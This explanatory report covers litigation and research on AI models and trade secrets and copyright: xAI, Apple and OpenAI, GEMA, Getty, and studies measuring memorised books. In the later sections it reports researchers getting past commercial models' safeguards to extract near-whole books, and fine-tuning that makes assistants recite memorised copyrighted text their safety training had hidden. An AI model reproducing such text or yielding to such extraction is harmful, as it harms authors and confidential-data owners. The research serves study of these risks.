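Lin gave xAI three weeks to improve its complaint. She refused its request for a six-month pause to investigate because xAI should have investigated the facts before suing (Bloomberg Law, *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI*, 2026). On June 15 she dismissed the revised complaint without permission to try again. She found that xAI had still not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from the former employees (Moreno, *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, 2026). xAI had argued that OpenAI persuaded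 Li to give up secrets while recruiting him, but Lin answered that asking a new hire to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft (Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*, 2026).

The court in Lin never had to decide whether xAI's code was a trade secret or how a plaintiff could prove that a stolen file had shaped a model. But the case shows why use is hard to prove. The evidence is on the rival's computers, and the plaintiff can demand it only after giving the judge a plausible reason to think it is there.

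### A labelling method the rival did not need

CreateAI, formerly TuSimple, was a pioneer of self-driving trucks. It dismissed its chief executive, Hou, in October 2022, and the next year he founded a competitor, Bot Auto. Midpage's *CreateAI Holdings, Inc. v. Bot Auto TX Inc* (2025) records that CreateAI sued in October 2024 under Texas trade secret law and asked for a temporary injunction to restrain Bot Auto until the trial. The trial judge refused after a two-day hearing, and CreateAI appealed.

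*What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) explains the September 2026 appeal decision. CreateAI's trucks relied on convolutional neural networks, an older design for recognising images. To train them, workers had to label the objects and hazards in pictures from thousands of miles of driving. CreateAI claimed that its methods for categorising and labelling this data were trade secrets. Bot Auto used a transformer, the design behind today's large language models, and transformers can learn much more from unlabelled data. Its system needed far less labelling by hand, and one network where CreateAI had used several.

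CreateAI pointed out that both it and Bot Auto sorted things into "red" and "green" classes. The Texas Court of Appeals held that such a general similarity did not show that Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's much more detailed scheme. The evidence also supported the view that the scheme was of little use to a transformer. Some of that evidence came from CreateAI's former chief executive, an interested witness, who called the older material "intrinsically incompatible" with the new technology.

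The decision has limited weight as a precedent. The judges were reviewing the refusal of a temporary injunction on a preliminary record, and asked only whether the trial judge had abused her discretion. They also relied on other grounds, finding that CreateAI's sensor layout was not secret because the company had shown it to investors, and that the company had not shown irreparable injury. Brown stresses that the case does not establish a rule that obsolete technology loses protection.

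Bot Auto's argument would help the manufacturer's old supplier less. A labelling convention prepares data for one kind of network and can lose its value when the network changes. But the pattern that appears three weeks before a breakdown is a fact about the machines, so a supplier that rebuilds its product on a new network design will still want to train on the records that contain it.

### Saying what the secret is

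Applied Predictive Technologies (APT) sells Test & Learn, predictive analytics software for retailers. Two consultants who had seen APT's materials later founded a competitor, MarketDial. APT sued, naming as its secrets a "Standard Deployment Guide", a "Partner Capabilities Briefing" and customised data feeds.

Farella Braun + Martel's *Why Distinguishing Trade Secrets From Public Knowledge Matters* describes why APT lost in the Federal Circuit in January 2026. APT named documents but never said which algorithms, workflows or settings in them were secret and which were common industry practice. APT also argued that the combination of features was a secret, but did not say how the combination differed from public knowledge. The court remarked at the hearing that it should not have to search hundreds of pages, or a 70-page slide deck, to find the secrets.

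Courts differ on how early a plaintiff must be this precise. According to Farella Braun + Martel, some accept broad descriptions while the parties exchange evidence, but expect the details by summary judgment, when a judge decides whether a trial is needed. California generally requires the details from the start.

A plaintiff with proof of theft can still lose a verdict by bundling secret and public material. In February 2018 three senior engineers left for XP Power from its competitor Comet, which makes components for chip-manufacturing equipment. They took thousands of confidential files and gave XP complete designs and a development plan within nine days. Comet first listed twenty secrets, then cut the list to five with the trial judge's encouragement. The jury awarded Comet $40 million.

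In *Comet Technologies USA, Inc. v. XP Power, LLC* (2026), the Ninth Circuit threw out the award and the injunction and ordered a new trial. Under the federal statute, a plaintiff must prove that others could not readily have worked out the information by proper means, such as taking a product apart or reading patents. The trial judge had instead told the jury that XP had to prove that they could. The error was not harmless, because XP's expert had testified that engineers could have learned significant parts of the designs legitimately. XP's misconduct did not rebut that testimony, since the statutory test is what a competent outsider could have found out, regardless of what XP did.

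Comet's damages calculation had a related weakness. Comet asked for the research costs XP had saved, and used its own internal accounts to calculate one total for each secret. Its expert assumed every confidential item in those accounts was valuable to XP. If some items turned out to be discoverable, nobody could tell how much to subtract from the total. Judge Bumatay dissented, because he thought the evidence was so strong that a correctly instructed jury would probably have reached the same verdict.

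Comet could claim saved costs although XP had not released a product by the time of the trial. The same theory would suit the manufacturer, whose records spared the supplier the expense of collecting its own. But twenty years of failure logs will include plenty that any maintenance engineer knows, and the manufacturer would have to separate that from the rest. If the software found a pattern that no one at the factory had noticed, the manufacturer might also have to identify a secret it never knew it had. A footnote in Beck Reed Riden quotes the law professor John Villasenor on a similar difficulty for owners of AI systems, who cannot simply tell a court that "whatever it is doing, it is our trade secret". The manufacturer would probably be safer claiming specific sets of records and explaining what competitors could not have learned without them.

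### Apple's suit against OpenAI

Apple sued OpenAI on July 10, 2026, along with OpenAI's hardware company io Products and two former Apple employees, Chang Liu and Tang Yew Tan. It alleges that former staff used its confidential information to help OpenAI develop consumer hardware. In August, Apple said that at least eleven more former employees had kept or used its information, and called this "misappropriation at the organizational level", according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

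The secrets in dispute concern devices, not models, but Apple has got further against OpenAI than xAI did in the same federal district. One likely reason is that Apple accuses people of acting on OpenAI's behalf, such as by using Apple's information to question Apple employees who applied for jobs. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026) reports that on October 13 Judge Edward Davila ordered OpenAI and the other defendants to hand over, on a fast schedule, copies of devices they had already collected for the case and documents used to interview Apple candidates. He also allowed Apple to question Liu, Tan and a third person under oath.

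He refused a request for all of OpenAI's research documents on metal finishes, power management and batteries, and told Apple to leave that request for the ordinary exchange of evidence. He postponed every request that relied on the term "Apple Originated Information", which he called "amorphous as currently defined", until Apple could offer a narrower definition.

Apple's forensic expert concluded that in March 2026 Liu used a file containing an Apple trade secret. The defendants' forensic expert reported no evidence that he had used such a file with any AI platform. Davila did not decide which expert was right, but he accepted that logs and other traces on the devices might disappear.

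OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to have forensic copies made of fourteen employees' devices (Levytam, *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets*, 2026). Davila said he was "highly likely" to grant Apple an injunction barring use (Claims Journal, *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker*, 2026). OpenAI has also accused a former employee of taking confidential files to Apple, and has asked for time to investigate and possibly file counterclaims (Law360, *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*). Apple says it could not find any such information.

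Apple was still filing details of the alleged thefts at the end of November (AppleInsider, *Blatant theft of Apple's trade secrets by OpenAI detailed in latest suit*, 2026). The trial will not begin before July 2027 (AppleInsider, *Apple and OpenAI won't face off over trade secrets until July 2027*, 2026), so the allegations on both sides remain unproved.

### Inferring use from outside

A plaintiff without access to a rival's systems has to argue from what it can observe from outside. Beck Reed Riden gathers cases where this worked. In *WeRide v. Huang* (2019), a self-driving car company accused its former chief executive of founding a competitor that used its source code. The competitor had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after another former WeRide employee's last day, and WeRide's expert testified that no one could have developed it independently in that time. The competitor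 had also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, an unusual position that WeRide's code required. The judge granted a preliminary injunction. In *Autodesk v. ZWCAD* (2015), a software company survived a motion to dismiss by alleging that a rival's program had the same odd bugs as its own.

Both kinds of evidence are weaker for AI models. Developers release new capabilities so often that a sudden improvement proves little, as Beck Reed Riden points out. A model trained on confidential data may also show nothing comparable to a copied bug. An outsider can't tell whether the old supplier's model gives better warnings because it learned from the manufacturer's records, because it learned from another customer's, or because the supplier used a better training method.

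### What discovery could show about a model

During discovery, each side can demand documents, data and testimony from the other. Beck Reed Riden warns that it may be impossible to tell whether a stolen file contributed to a capability without deep access to training data, weights and development history, and quotes AI executives who admit that they do not fully understand their own models. This makes it hard to find a secret by inspecting the weights, but it matters less for proving use, because much of the proof is in records about the training.

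The first thing to ask for is the data manifest, a list of the files or datasets that went into a training run. It could show directly that the manufacturer's records were among them. The manufacturer would also need the programs that cleaned the data, because a supplier that removed names and serial numbers will hold files that no longer match the originals. If the supplier kept no manifest, copies of the training data or its storage logs might provide the same evidence.

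Training logs record when each run took place, its settings, and how the model's error changed. Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at successive points in training. If the supplier added the manufacturer's records in March and the model's warnings about one type of pump improved in the next checkpoint, the improvement is evidence that the records helped, though other changes that month could explain it. Engineers may also have stated in messages why they wanted the data.

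The strongest test is to train the model again without the disputed records and compare. If $D$ is the set of records, $\theta$ the weights trained with them and $\theta_{-D}$ the weights trained without them, an expert can measure

$$\Delta = L_{\text{test}}(\theta_{-D}) - L_{\text{test}}(\theta)$$

where $L_{\text{test}}$ is the error on breakdowns that neither version saw in training. A clearly positive $\Delta$ means that the records made the model better. Training involves chance, so the expert should repeat both runs several times to make sure that the gap is not an accident. To meet the objection that sank Comet's damages, the expert could then leave out only the records that the manufacturer can show to be secret. Repeating the whole training of a large model would usually cost too much, but repeating a fine-tuning run on one customer's data may be affordable.

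Tests of the finished model are cheaper and less conclusive. An expert could feed it invented machine histories that contain the manufacturer's particular mix of vibration, temperature and maintenance, without the usual warning signs, and see whether it raises an alarm. If a rival's model that was not trained on the records also raises the alarm, the pattern may be something the industry can find for itself. Tests for memorised text, like those researchers run on books, would probably miss the use, because a model can predict a failure without being able to reproduce any log entry.

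The manufacturer would have one advantage over xAI, since the supplier cannot deny having received the records. If the manifest shows that they were used in training, the parties would then dispute whether the supplier had permission and whether running the trained model counts as continuing to use the records. The courts in these cases did not decide the second question.

A supplier will object that its weights and logs are its own trade secrets and contain other customers' data. Courts commonly respond by letting only outside lawyers and experts see the material. Davila's order suggests that the scope of a request matters as much, and that a judge who refuses a request for "all documents" about a line of research may still order disclosure of the manifest and checkpoints for one named model.

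The manufacturer would also have to act quickly. Beck Reed Riden advises sending a demand to preserve evidence no later than the day of filing, because a defendant has the most reason to destroy engineering records and development histories. With a continually learning model, evidence can be lost even if no one means to destroy it. Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours. A supplier that trained at that pace and kept only recent checkpoints could overwrite the version that first learned from the records before the manufacturer sent its demand.

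## Song lyrics and photographs: whether weights contain a copy

None of the trade secret suits settled whether a company that keeps running a trained model is still using what went into it, but copyright courts have come closer to that question. Because copyright gives authors control over copies of their work, a judge may have to decide whether a model's weights are a copy. In November 2025, a London judge held that an image generator's weights were not a copy of the photographs used to train it. A week later, a Munich court held that the weights of two language models contained the words of nine songs.

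### The Munich case

GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters and music publishers, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs, including the pop hit "Atemlos" and Herbert Grönemeyer's "Männer". The judgment of Munich Regional Court I (LG München I), *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), records that both sides agreed the lyrics had been in the training data. With web search off, GEMA's lawyers had asked ChatGPT for the text of each song, then for the chorus and the verses. GPT-4 and GPT-4o returned recognisable lyrics, often mixed with invented lines.

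OpenAI said that its models stored no texts, that their parameters reflected patterns learned from the whole training set, and that nobody could point to a set of numbers that was "Atemlos". It added that GEMA had provoked the answers by retrying its questions and by using a version of the chatbot set up as an expert on lyrics. To show how easily a user can steer a model, OpenAI submitted a puzzle of thirteen small tasks, such as multiplying six by six and giving the surname of Germany's goalkeeper at the 2014 World Cup. Together, the answers formed lines from two of the songs.

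The judges thought the simple prompts helped GEMA, because asking for a lyric by title is very different from dictating it almost word by word. They held that when the training data is known, a court can establish memorisation by comparing that data with the model's output, as long as the prompts are simple and the matching text is long enough. They found these lyrics too long and complex for the match to be a coincidence.

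The judges then had to decide whether a memorised lyric is legally a copy. The EU's copyright directive of 2001 covers reproduction "by any means and in any form", and German courts treat any physical fixation of a work as a copy if people can perceive it, directly or with equipment. The judges compared the weights to an MP3 file, which discards much of the original recording and is still a copy, and to a kind of JPEG image that spreads its information across the file. They ruled that the memorised lyrics were copies because a user with a screen could bring them out with a simple question.

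OpenAI's argument that no identifiable record existed failed for the same reason. Some legal scholars had relied on decisions of the EU's top court to argue that a copy must be clearly delimited. The Munich judges answered that those decisions were about what counts as a protected work. One of them held that the taste of a cream cheese was too subjective to qualify.

The judges also declined to settle how memorisation works. They said it made no difference whether one spoke of the model storing the lyrics or, as OpenAI preferred, of its parameters reflecting what it had learned. It mattered only that the lyrics could be reproduced from the model. This approach spares a court from resolving an open scientific question, but it makes the finding depend heavily on the test prompts. A lyric that the model produces only after elaborate prompting would be a harder case.

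### What the Munich judges let developers absorb

OpenAI's other main defence was the EU's exception for text and data mining, the automated analysis of works to find patterns, trends and correlations. The judges treated preparing the training data, training the model and answering users as separate stages. The exception allows developers to make copies while preparing the data. It also allows the analysis to move what the judges called mere information into the parameters, including rules of syntax, common expressions and connections between meanings. Copyright does not protect such information, so extracting it does not harm the author.

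Memorising a whole lyric went beyond what the exception covers. The copy left in the weights did not serve any further analysis, and it interfered with the songwriter's right to exploit the song. The judges wrote that if developers cannot prevent memorisation, the exception does not cover training on protected works at all. They saw no reason for authors to bear a risk that came entirely from developers.

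The judges also found a copy where much of an answer was wrong. For "Männer", the model reproduced exactly four lines totalling fifteen words and invented other lines. The judges found those fifteen words original enough for protection and still recognizable among the invented lines.

The court banned OpenAI from reproducing the nine lyrics in its models and in its chatbot's answers, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach. It also ordered OpenAI to disclose its use of the lyrics and the revenue from it, and held it liable for damages. The law firm Hogan Lovells describes the ban on reproduction in the models as covering storage on infrastructure in Germany. OpenAI had argued that nobody yet knew how to make a model unlearn one text, and had asked for at least six months to comply. The judges refused the extra time because OpenAI had known of GEMA's complaint for over a year, in which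 it could have bought a licence or, by its own estimate of six months, trained a new model.

### The London case

*Getty Images v Stability AI*, decided by the High Court of Justice in 2025, began as a much larger dispute. Getty, which licenses photographs, accused Stability AI of scraping millions of them to train Stable Diffusion, a model that starts from random noise and removes it in steps until an image matches the user's request. Getty dropped most of its claims shortly before closing submissions. It had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom, and Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed images, which gave Getty most of what it could have won on that point.

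Getty's remaining claim was about importing. The Copyright, Designs and Patents Act 1988 makes it unlawful to import or distribute an article while knowing, or having reason to believe, that it is an "infringing copy". The term includes an imported article whose making would have infringed copyright if done in the UK. Getty argued that producing the weights had involved copying its photographs, so the weights were an infringing copy wherever they were made. It expressly did not argue that the model was a copy of any photograph or stored a copy of one.

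Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted parts of Getty's case. She read the word "article" widely enough to include something intangible, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Getty fails in the UK courts in its secondary copyright infringement claims* explains how she went from there to interpreting "infringing copy". Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that she treated downloads of the weights in the UK as importation. She also found evidence that Getty's works had been used in training, probably in the United States, and said that Stability would have had the necessary knowledge if the model had been an infringing copy.

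The claim failed because the judge held that an infringing copy must itself be a copy. It was not enough that Stability had made copies while making the model. In a passage that the law firm Wiggin (2025) reproduces, she wrote that training on the photographs changes the weights but does not store the photographs in them. The weights are "purely the product of the patterns and features which they have learnt". Adde (2026), in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, stresses that on the evidence the weights had never contained a copy.

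The size of the file makes that finding easier to believe. Early versions of Stable Diffusion take up roughly four gigabytes, and their training images came from a collection of more than two billion. That leaves, on average,

$$\frac{4 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}}{2 \times 10^{9}\ \text{images}} = 2\ \text{bytes per image}$$

and a single uncompressed colour pixel needs three. So the model cannot have stored every photograph. The average says much less about any particular photograph, because training does not share out a model's capacity evenly. The Munich judges cited research that linked memorisation to material that appears many times in the training data, as popular lyrics do on the web. All nine of GEMA's lyrics together come to perhaps fifteen kilobytes of text, which would take up a negligible part of a large model. A size comparison is therefore a good answer to the charge that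 a model is a compressed archive of its training data, and a poor answer to the charge that it contains "Atemlos".

### Whether the courts disagree

Much of the conflict between the two rulings comes from the different evidence before each court. If GEMA had conceded that the model stored nothing and offered no matching outputs, as Getty did, the Munich judges would have had no basis for finding memorisation, and they had already said that a model may absorb information from a text. If Getty had shown Stable Diffusion returning one of its photographs whenever a user typed the caption, Smith's finding that the weights stored no photographs would have been in dispute, and her reasoning leaves room for a different answer. Such evidence was possible, since researchers led by Nicholas Carlini had recovered about a hundred training images from Stable Diffusion in 2023, but Getty would have needed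 it for its own photographs.

Neither court held that a model is a copy merely because its developer trained it on protected works, though both groups of rights holders would have liked that result. Getty put almost that argument to Smith, who called it "entirely misconceived". The Munich judges reached a similar position by different reasoning, allowing mere information to pass into the parameters.

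The two courts still disagree in part. The Munich judges inferred from the model's output that it contained the lyrics, and treated the mechanism as irrelevant. In London, Smith reasoned from what the weights are and how training produces them. If a photograph did come out of Stability's model, the company could still argue in London that the model had computed it afresh and stored nothing. Smith did not decide whether that argument would work, but the Munich court has already rejected it. Smith was also interpreting British rules on imported articles, while the Munich judges were interpreting a European right that covers copies in any form.

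The view that the two rulings differ more on proof than on principle is mostly right. It explains why each side won or lost more reliably than it predicts what an English court would do with GEMA's screenshots.

### Where the disputes stand

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal is before the Higher Regional Court in Munich, and Getty took its case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026. Pinsent Masons warned in *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* that the appeal would leave part of the law open. An obvious reason is that Getty abandoned its claim about the training itself, and the appeal judges can only review what Smith decided.

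The EU's Court of Justice may settle some of the European questions first. In Like Company v Google, a case about Google's chatbot Gemini and a press publisher's articles, a Hungarian court asked it whether training a model amounts to reproduction, among other questions. GEMA complained that the Hungarian court had described the technology imprecisely, and asked the Munich judges to suspend its case and send their own questions to the Court of Justice. The judges refused because they had no doubt about what the law meant. An Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, has since suggested in a non-binding opinion that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. Holding Google liable for those responses would not decide whether the weights contain a copy, because a chatbot can reproduce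 an article it has just looked up online.

On 31 July 2026 GEMA won a second case in the same Munich regional court, this time against Suno, a company whose AI generates music. *KI-Urteil* (2026), a report on the German music site laut.de, lists the six songs in dispute, among them "Daddy Cool", "Mambo No. 5" and "Forever Young". Suno denied copying directly but admitted that it had used "Forever Young" during development. According to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026), GEMA complained that Suno had stored and used the hits in a way that made the results almost indistinguishable from the originals. Suno must give information about its profits, and it can still appeal.

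The order in LG München I (2026) goes further than the one against OpenAI by forbidding Suno to copy the songs for training in the United States. Getty had lost its training claim in London because the training had happened abroad. In the OpenAI case, the Munich judges had said that the applicable law is that of the country for which the owner seeks protection. Under that rule, the court in the Suno case presumably had to ask whether American law allowed the copying.

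### The American question

American courts mostly look at the act of training. A developer that copies books to train a model has usually made copies that need a legal defense, whatever the weights contain, and the usual defense is fair use. A judge deciding fair use weighs the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the original.

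In Kadrey v. Meta, a group of authors sued over the use of their books to train Meta's Llama models. In June 2025 the federal judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would be unlawful in many cases, because a flood of AI-written books could damage the market for the originals, but these authors had offered no useful evidence of such damage. Experts could not get Llama to produce more than about fifty words from any of the books. Chhabria treated this as one consideration in deciding whether the training was fair use, whereas in Munich it would have counted towards finding that the model contained no copy.

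Thomson Reuters v. Ross concerned a legal search tool that Ross Intelligence had trained on material derived from headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that Thomson Reuters writes for its Westlaw database. In February 2025 the trial judge rejected Ross's fair use defence, largely because Ross was building a competitor to Westlaw. The appeal, decided by the Third Circuit in September 2026, concerned whether the headnotes were original enough for copyright and whether Ross's use was fair. Neither question required the judges to decide whether Ross's software contained the headnotes.

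### What carries over to trade secrets

Copyright protects only the wording of the troubleshooting playbook for the manufacturer whose old supplier trained a model on its records. If the supplier's model reproduces that wording, the manufacturer could closely follow GEMA's method by proving that the playbook was in the training data, asking the model plain questions and comparing the answers with the text.

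LG München I found that OpenAI's model contained song lyrics without identifying where in the weights they were stored. This should help a manufacturer in a trade secret case when the supplier argues that no part of the weights corresponds to the manufacturer's information. The court also held OpenAI liable for the model's answers because its users had asked simple questions. That reasoning should help the manufacturer too, since a rival factory that asks the model when to service a pump is asking a similarly simple question.

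The limits on GEMA's victory would not restrict the manufacturer's claim in the same way. The Munich judges let developers move mere information into the parameters because copyright does not protect information, whereas trade secret law does. Smith's description of weights as the product of learned patterns cleared Stability, but if the patterns came from confidential failure records, the manufacturer's lawyer could quote it to argue that the developer had used those records. Unlike a songwriter, the manufacturer would also have to show secrecy and a breach of duty.

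Getty's failed argument has a better chance in trade secret law too. Getty wanted the court to condemn a product because of how it was made, even though it contained no copy. The EU's trade secrets directive has a rule of that kind in its provisions on "infringing goods". Smith was willing to treat downloaded weights as an imported article, which is mildly encouraging for a manufacturer who argues that a model counts as goods. But she was interpreting a different statute, and her reading would not obviously help where the supplier keeps the model on its own servers.

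The manufacturer would find it harder than GEMA to prove its case from outputs, because a matching output would be too short to rule out chance. The chorus that ChatGPT reproduced from the song "36 Grad" has 25 words. If a model that had never seen the song guessed each next word correctly one time in ten, it would produce the whole chorus with a probability of $10^{-25}$. A failure pattern might consist of a vibration range, a temperature range and a number of weeks since the last service. If each has ten plausible values, a model that had never seen the records would guess all three once in a thousand attempts. The real probability would be far higher, because the machines obey the same physics in every factory. A matching warning would therefore prove little alone, and the manufacturer would need the training records and the comparison with a retrained model.

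Winning may also be worth less to the manufacturer than to GEMA. The lyrics of "Atemlos" were public before the case and remain protected after it, so GEMA can bring the same claim against the next company whose model reproduces them. If a chatbot has already revealed the playbook to the whole industry, the manufacturer may get only damages.

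## Books recovered from language models: telling memorised text from general ability

The Munich judges inferred what OpenAI's models contained from the lyrics the models produced. Researchers who have a model's weights can calculate how likely it is to produce a given passage without having to generate it. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models with published weights. The books came from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books that several developers had used for training. The researchers picked half of them at random. The other half included bestsellers, obscure titles and works by the plaintiffs in *Kadrey v. Meta*.

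### The probability of a passage

A language model writes one token at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Cooper and colleagues cut each book into overlapping stretches of 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50, and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50 (about 38 words). If $p_t$ is the probability that the model gives to the book's actual token at step $t$, the whole continuation has probability

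$$p = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_{50}$$

This product shrinks quickly. If the model gives each correct token a probability of 0.98, the passage has probability $0.98^{50} \approx 0.36$, and the model will write it out about one time in three. Even at 0.9 per token, the probability is only $0.9^{50} \approx 0.005$, or one in 200. At 0.5 it is about one in a quadrillion. Ordinary prose is not predictable enough for every token to have a probability near 0.9 over 38 words, so a high probability for a passage of this length nearly always means the model has memorised it.

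Cooper and colleagues counted a passage as extracted if the model gave it a probability of at least 0.001, which requires an average of about 0.87 per token. Some passages scored far higher. One of Meta's first Llama models gave a quotation from *The Great Gatsby* a probability of 0.35, an average of about 0.98 per token. For each book, the researchers then calculated coverage, the share of the text that falls inside at least one extracted passage.

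### One book in full, another hardly at all

Coverage varied enormously. The table compares three models trained on Books3 and counts only passages that a model would reproduce at least 1% of the time. *Sandman Slim* is a novel by Richard Kadrey, the first-named plaintiff in the case against Meta.

| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
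| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Most models had memorised little or nothing of most books. On average, Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce only about 0.6% of random passages from Books3, but it had memorised essentially all of *Harry Potter* and George Orwell's *1984*. Given a few opening words, it generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page *Harry Potter* book. A developer's claim that its model memorises very little can therefore be true even if the model has memorised a particular author's book.

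Popularity explains part of the difference, since famous books, like GEMA's hit songs, recur in the training data. Larger models also generally memorise more. But Llama 1 65B and Llama 3.1 70B memorised different amounts even though they are almost the same size, came from the same company and both trained on Books3. For *The Alchemist*, Llama 3.1 70B had a coverage of about 49%, against 4% and 6% for models of similar size from DeepSeek and Alibaba. The manufacturer could use its old supplier's data manifest to prove that a book was in the training data, but that would not show that the model can recite it.

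The figures also depend on how much of the book the tester supplies. Coverage of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* was about 12.5% when Llama 3.1 70B was given 50 tokens before each passage, and nearly 80% when it was given 800. Two honest experts testing the same model on the same book could therefore give a court very different figures.

### Ruling out a lucky guess

A model can produce a sentence from a book it has not memorised if the sentence is famous or predictable. Cooper and colleagues checked for this with Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books. The only passages Phi 4 could reproduce from Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power* were widely copied quotations, including some from the King James Bible. The researchers also tested Llama on books published after its training. Llama had less than a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of reproducing any passage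 from one 2025 novel, apart from the copyright notice and popular quotations.

Shorter passages are much less reliable evidence of memorisation. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia articles. It correctly completed 7.54% of ten-token endings from articles in its training data, and about a quarter of that rate from articles it had never seen. So roughly a quarter of the apparent memorisation came from the text being predictable.

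Their remedy is to score the disputed text alongside comparable texts that the model cannot have seen. With $N$ of these control texts, they calculate

$$\hat p = \frac{1 + \text{number of controls scoring at least as high as the disputed text}}{N + 1}$$

and claim memorisation only if $\hat p$ is small. The manufacturer could use 99 maintenance reports that it wrote after the supplier stopped receiving them. If the model gives a disputed report a higher probability than all 99, then $\hat p = 1/100$, and the method would wrongly accuse a model that had never seen the report at most one time in a hundred. The guarantee holds only if the controls really are comparable. If the manufacturer has since replaced its machines or changed its reporting template, the old reports could score higher for reasons unrelated to memorisation.

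The method can also detect text that a model would almost never generate. For 50-token passages from books, the threshold for Llama 3.1 70B fell as low as $10^{-27}$. A plaintiff might therefore prove that weights hold a passage that no user will ever see, so the researchers call a passage extractable only if the model is also nearly certain to generate it within a realistic number of attempts. A low score does not prove that the model lacks the text, because the model may hold it in a form that this test does not detect.

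Counting only exact matches further underestimates how much text can be extracted. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that allowing a few changed tokens raised the share of extractable Wikipedia passages from 1.42% to 2.57% for the same OLMo model. Some passages with no risk of exact reproduction had a probability above 0.85 of being reproduced as a near copy.

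### Commercial models, before and after fine-tuning

The owners of commercial models keep the weights private and add safeguards against reciting books. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four such models in August and September 2025. Newer models have since superseded all four. The researchers counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8% of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They had to get around the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1, but not those of the other two. Most runs on other books recovered 10% or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them.

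Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, found that further training can make an assistant reproduce memorised text that it does not normally produce. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never matched a book for more than 26 words in a row. After fine-tuning only on novels by Haruki Murakami, the models reproduced text from books by more than 30 unrelated authors, sometimes more than 80% of a book, and the longest run exceeded 460 words.

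Murakami's novels do not contain the other authors' sentences, so the models must have learned those sentences before fine-tuning. The researchers checked this by changing the fine-tuning data. Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright and almost certainly in the original training data, worked about as well as Murakami's, while machine-written stories had little effect. Llama 3.1 405B gave more direct evidence, because Meta published versions from before and after its training as an assistant. Coverage reached 92% in the earlier version and fell to between 10% and 25% in the assistant. It rose again to between 50% and 80% after fine-tuning on Murakami, so Meta's assistant training had hidden the text without removing it.

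The headline percentages need care because Liu and colleagues counted any match of five words or more. In the tests on unrelated authors, about 77% of the covered text lay in runs of only five to nine words, a length at which chance matches are a serious problem. But their controls put the chance level well below their results, and the long runs are hard to attribute to chance. For GPT-4o, runs of more than 50 words covered 69% of Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*.

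The litigator Sarah Tishler argues in *Verbatim Recall In LLMs* (2026) that a company might extract another company's confidential information by fine-tuning a commercial model on its own files. She sees no reason why the mechanism would not apply to business information, but Liu and colleagues' findings provide a fairly good one. They found that models recited popular books much more than obscure ones, and a confidential report that entered the training data once is more like an obscure book than like *Twilight*. They did not test business records. Tishler's other warning is stronger. A company that tells a court it took reasonable steps to protect a trade secret may be relying on a supplier's assurance that models do not store data, and these experiments contradict that assurance.

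### How much a model has room for

Recitation tests show whether a model has memorised particular texts, while *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured the total amount a model can store. The researchers trained small models on sequences of random tokens, which contain no grammar or facts to learn, so any success at predicting them has to come from memory. Each token came from a list of 2,048 and so carried 11 bits, which made 704 bits for a sequence of 64 tokens. As the researchers added more sequences, the total a model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

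Other estimates differ. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) puts the published range at 2 to 4 bits, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 in its own family of models. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters that trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits each, its parameters could hold

$$\frac{8 \times 10^{9} \times 3.6}{8} = 3.6 \times 10^{9}\ \text{bytes}$$

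or 3.6 gigabytes. That is about 0.05% of the training text, but still room for some 13,000 books the length of *The Great Gatsby*.

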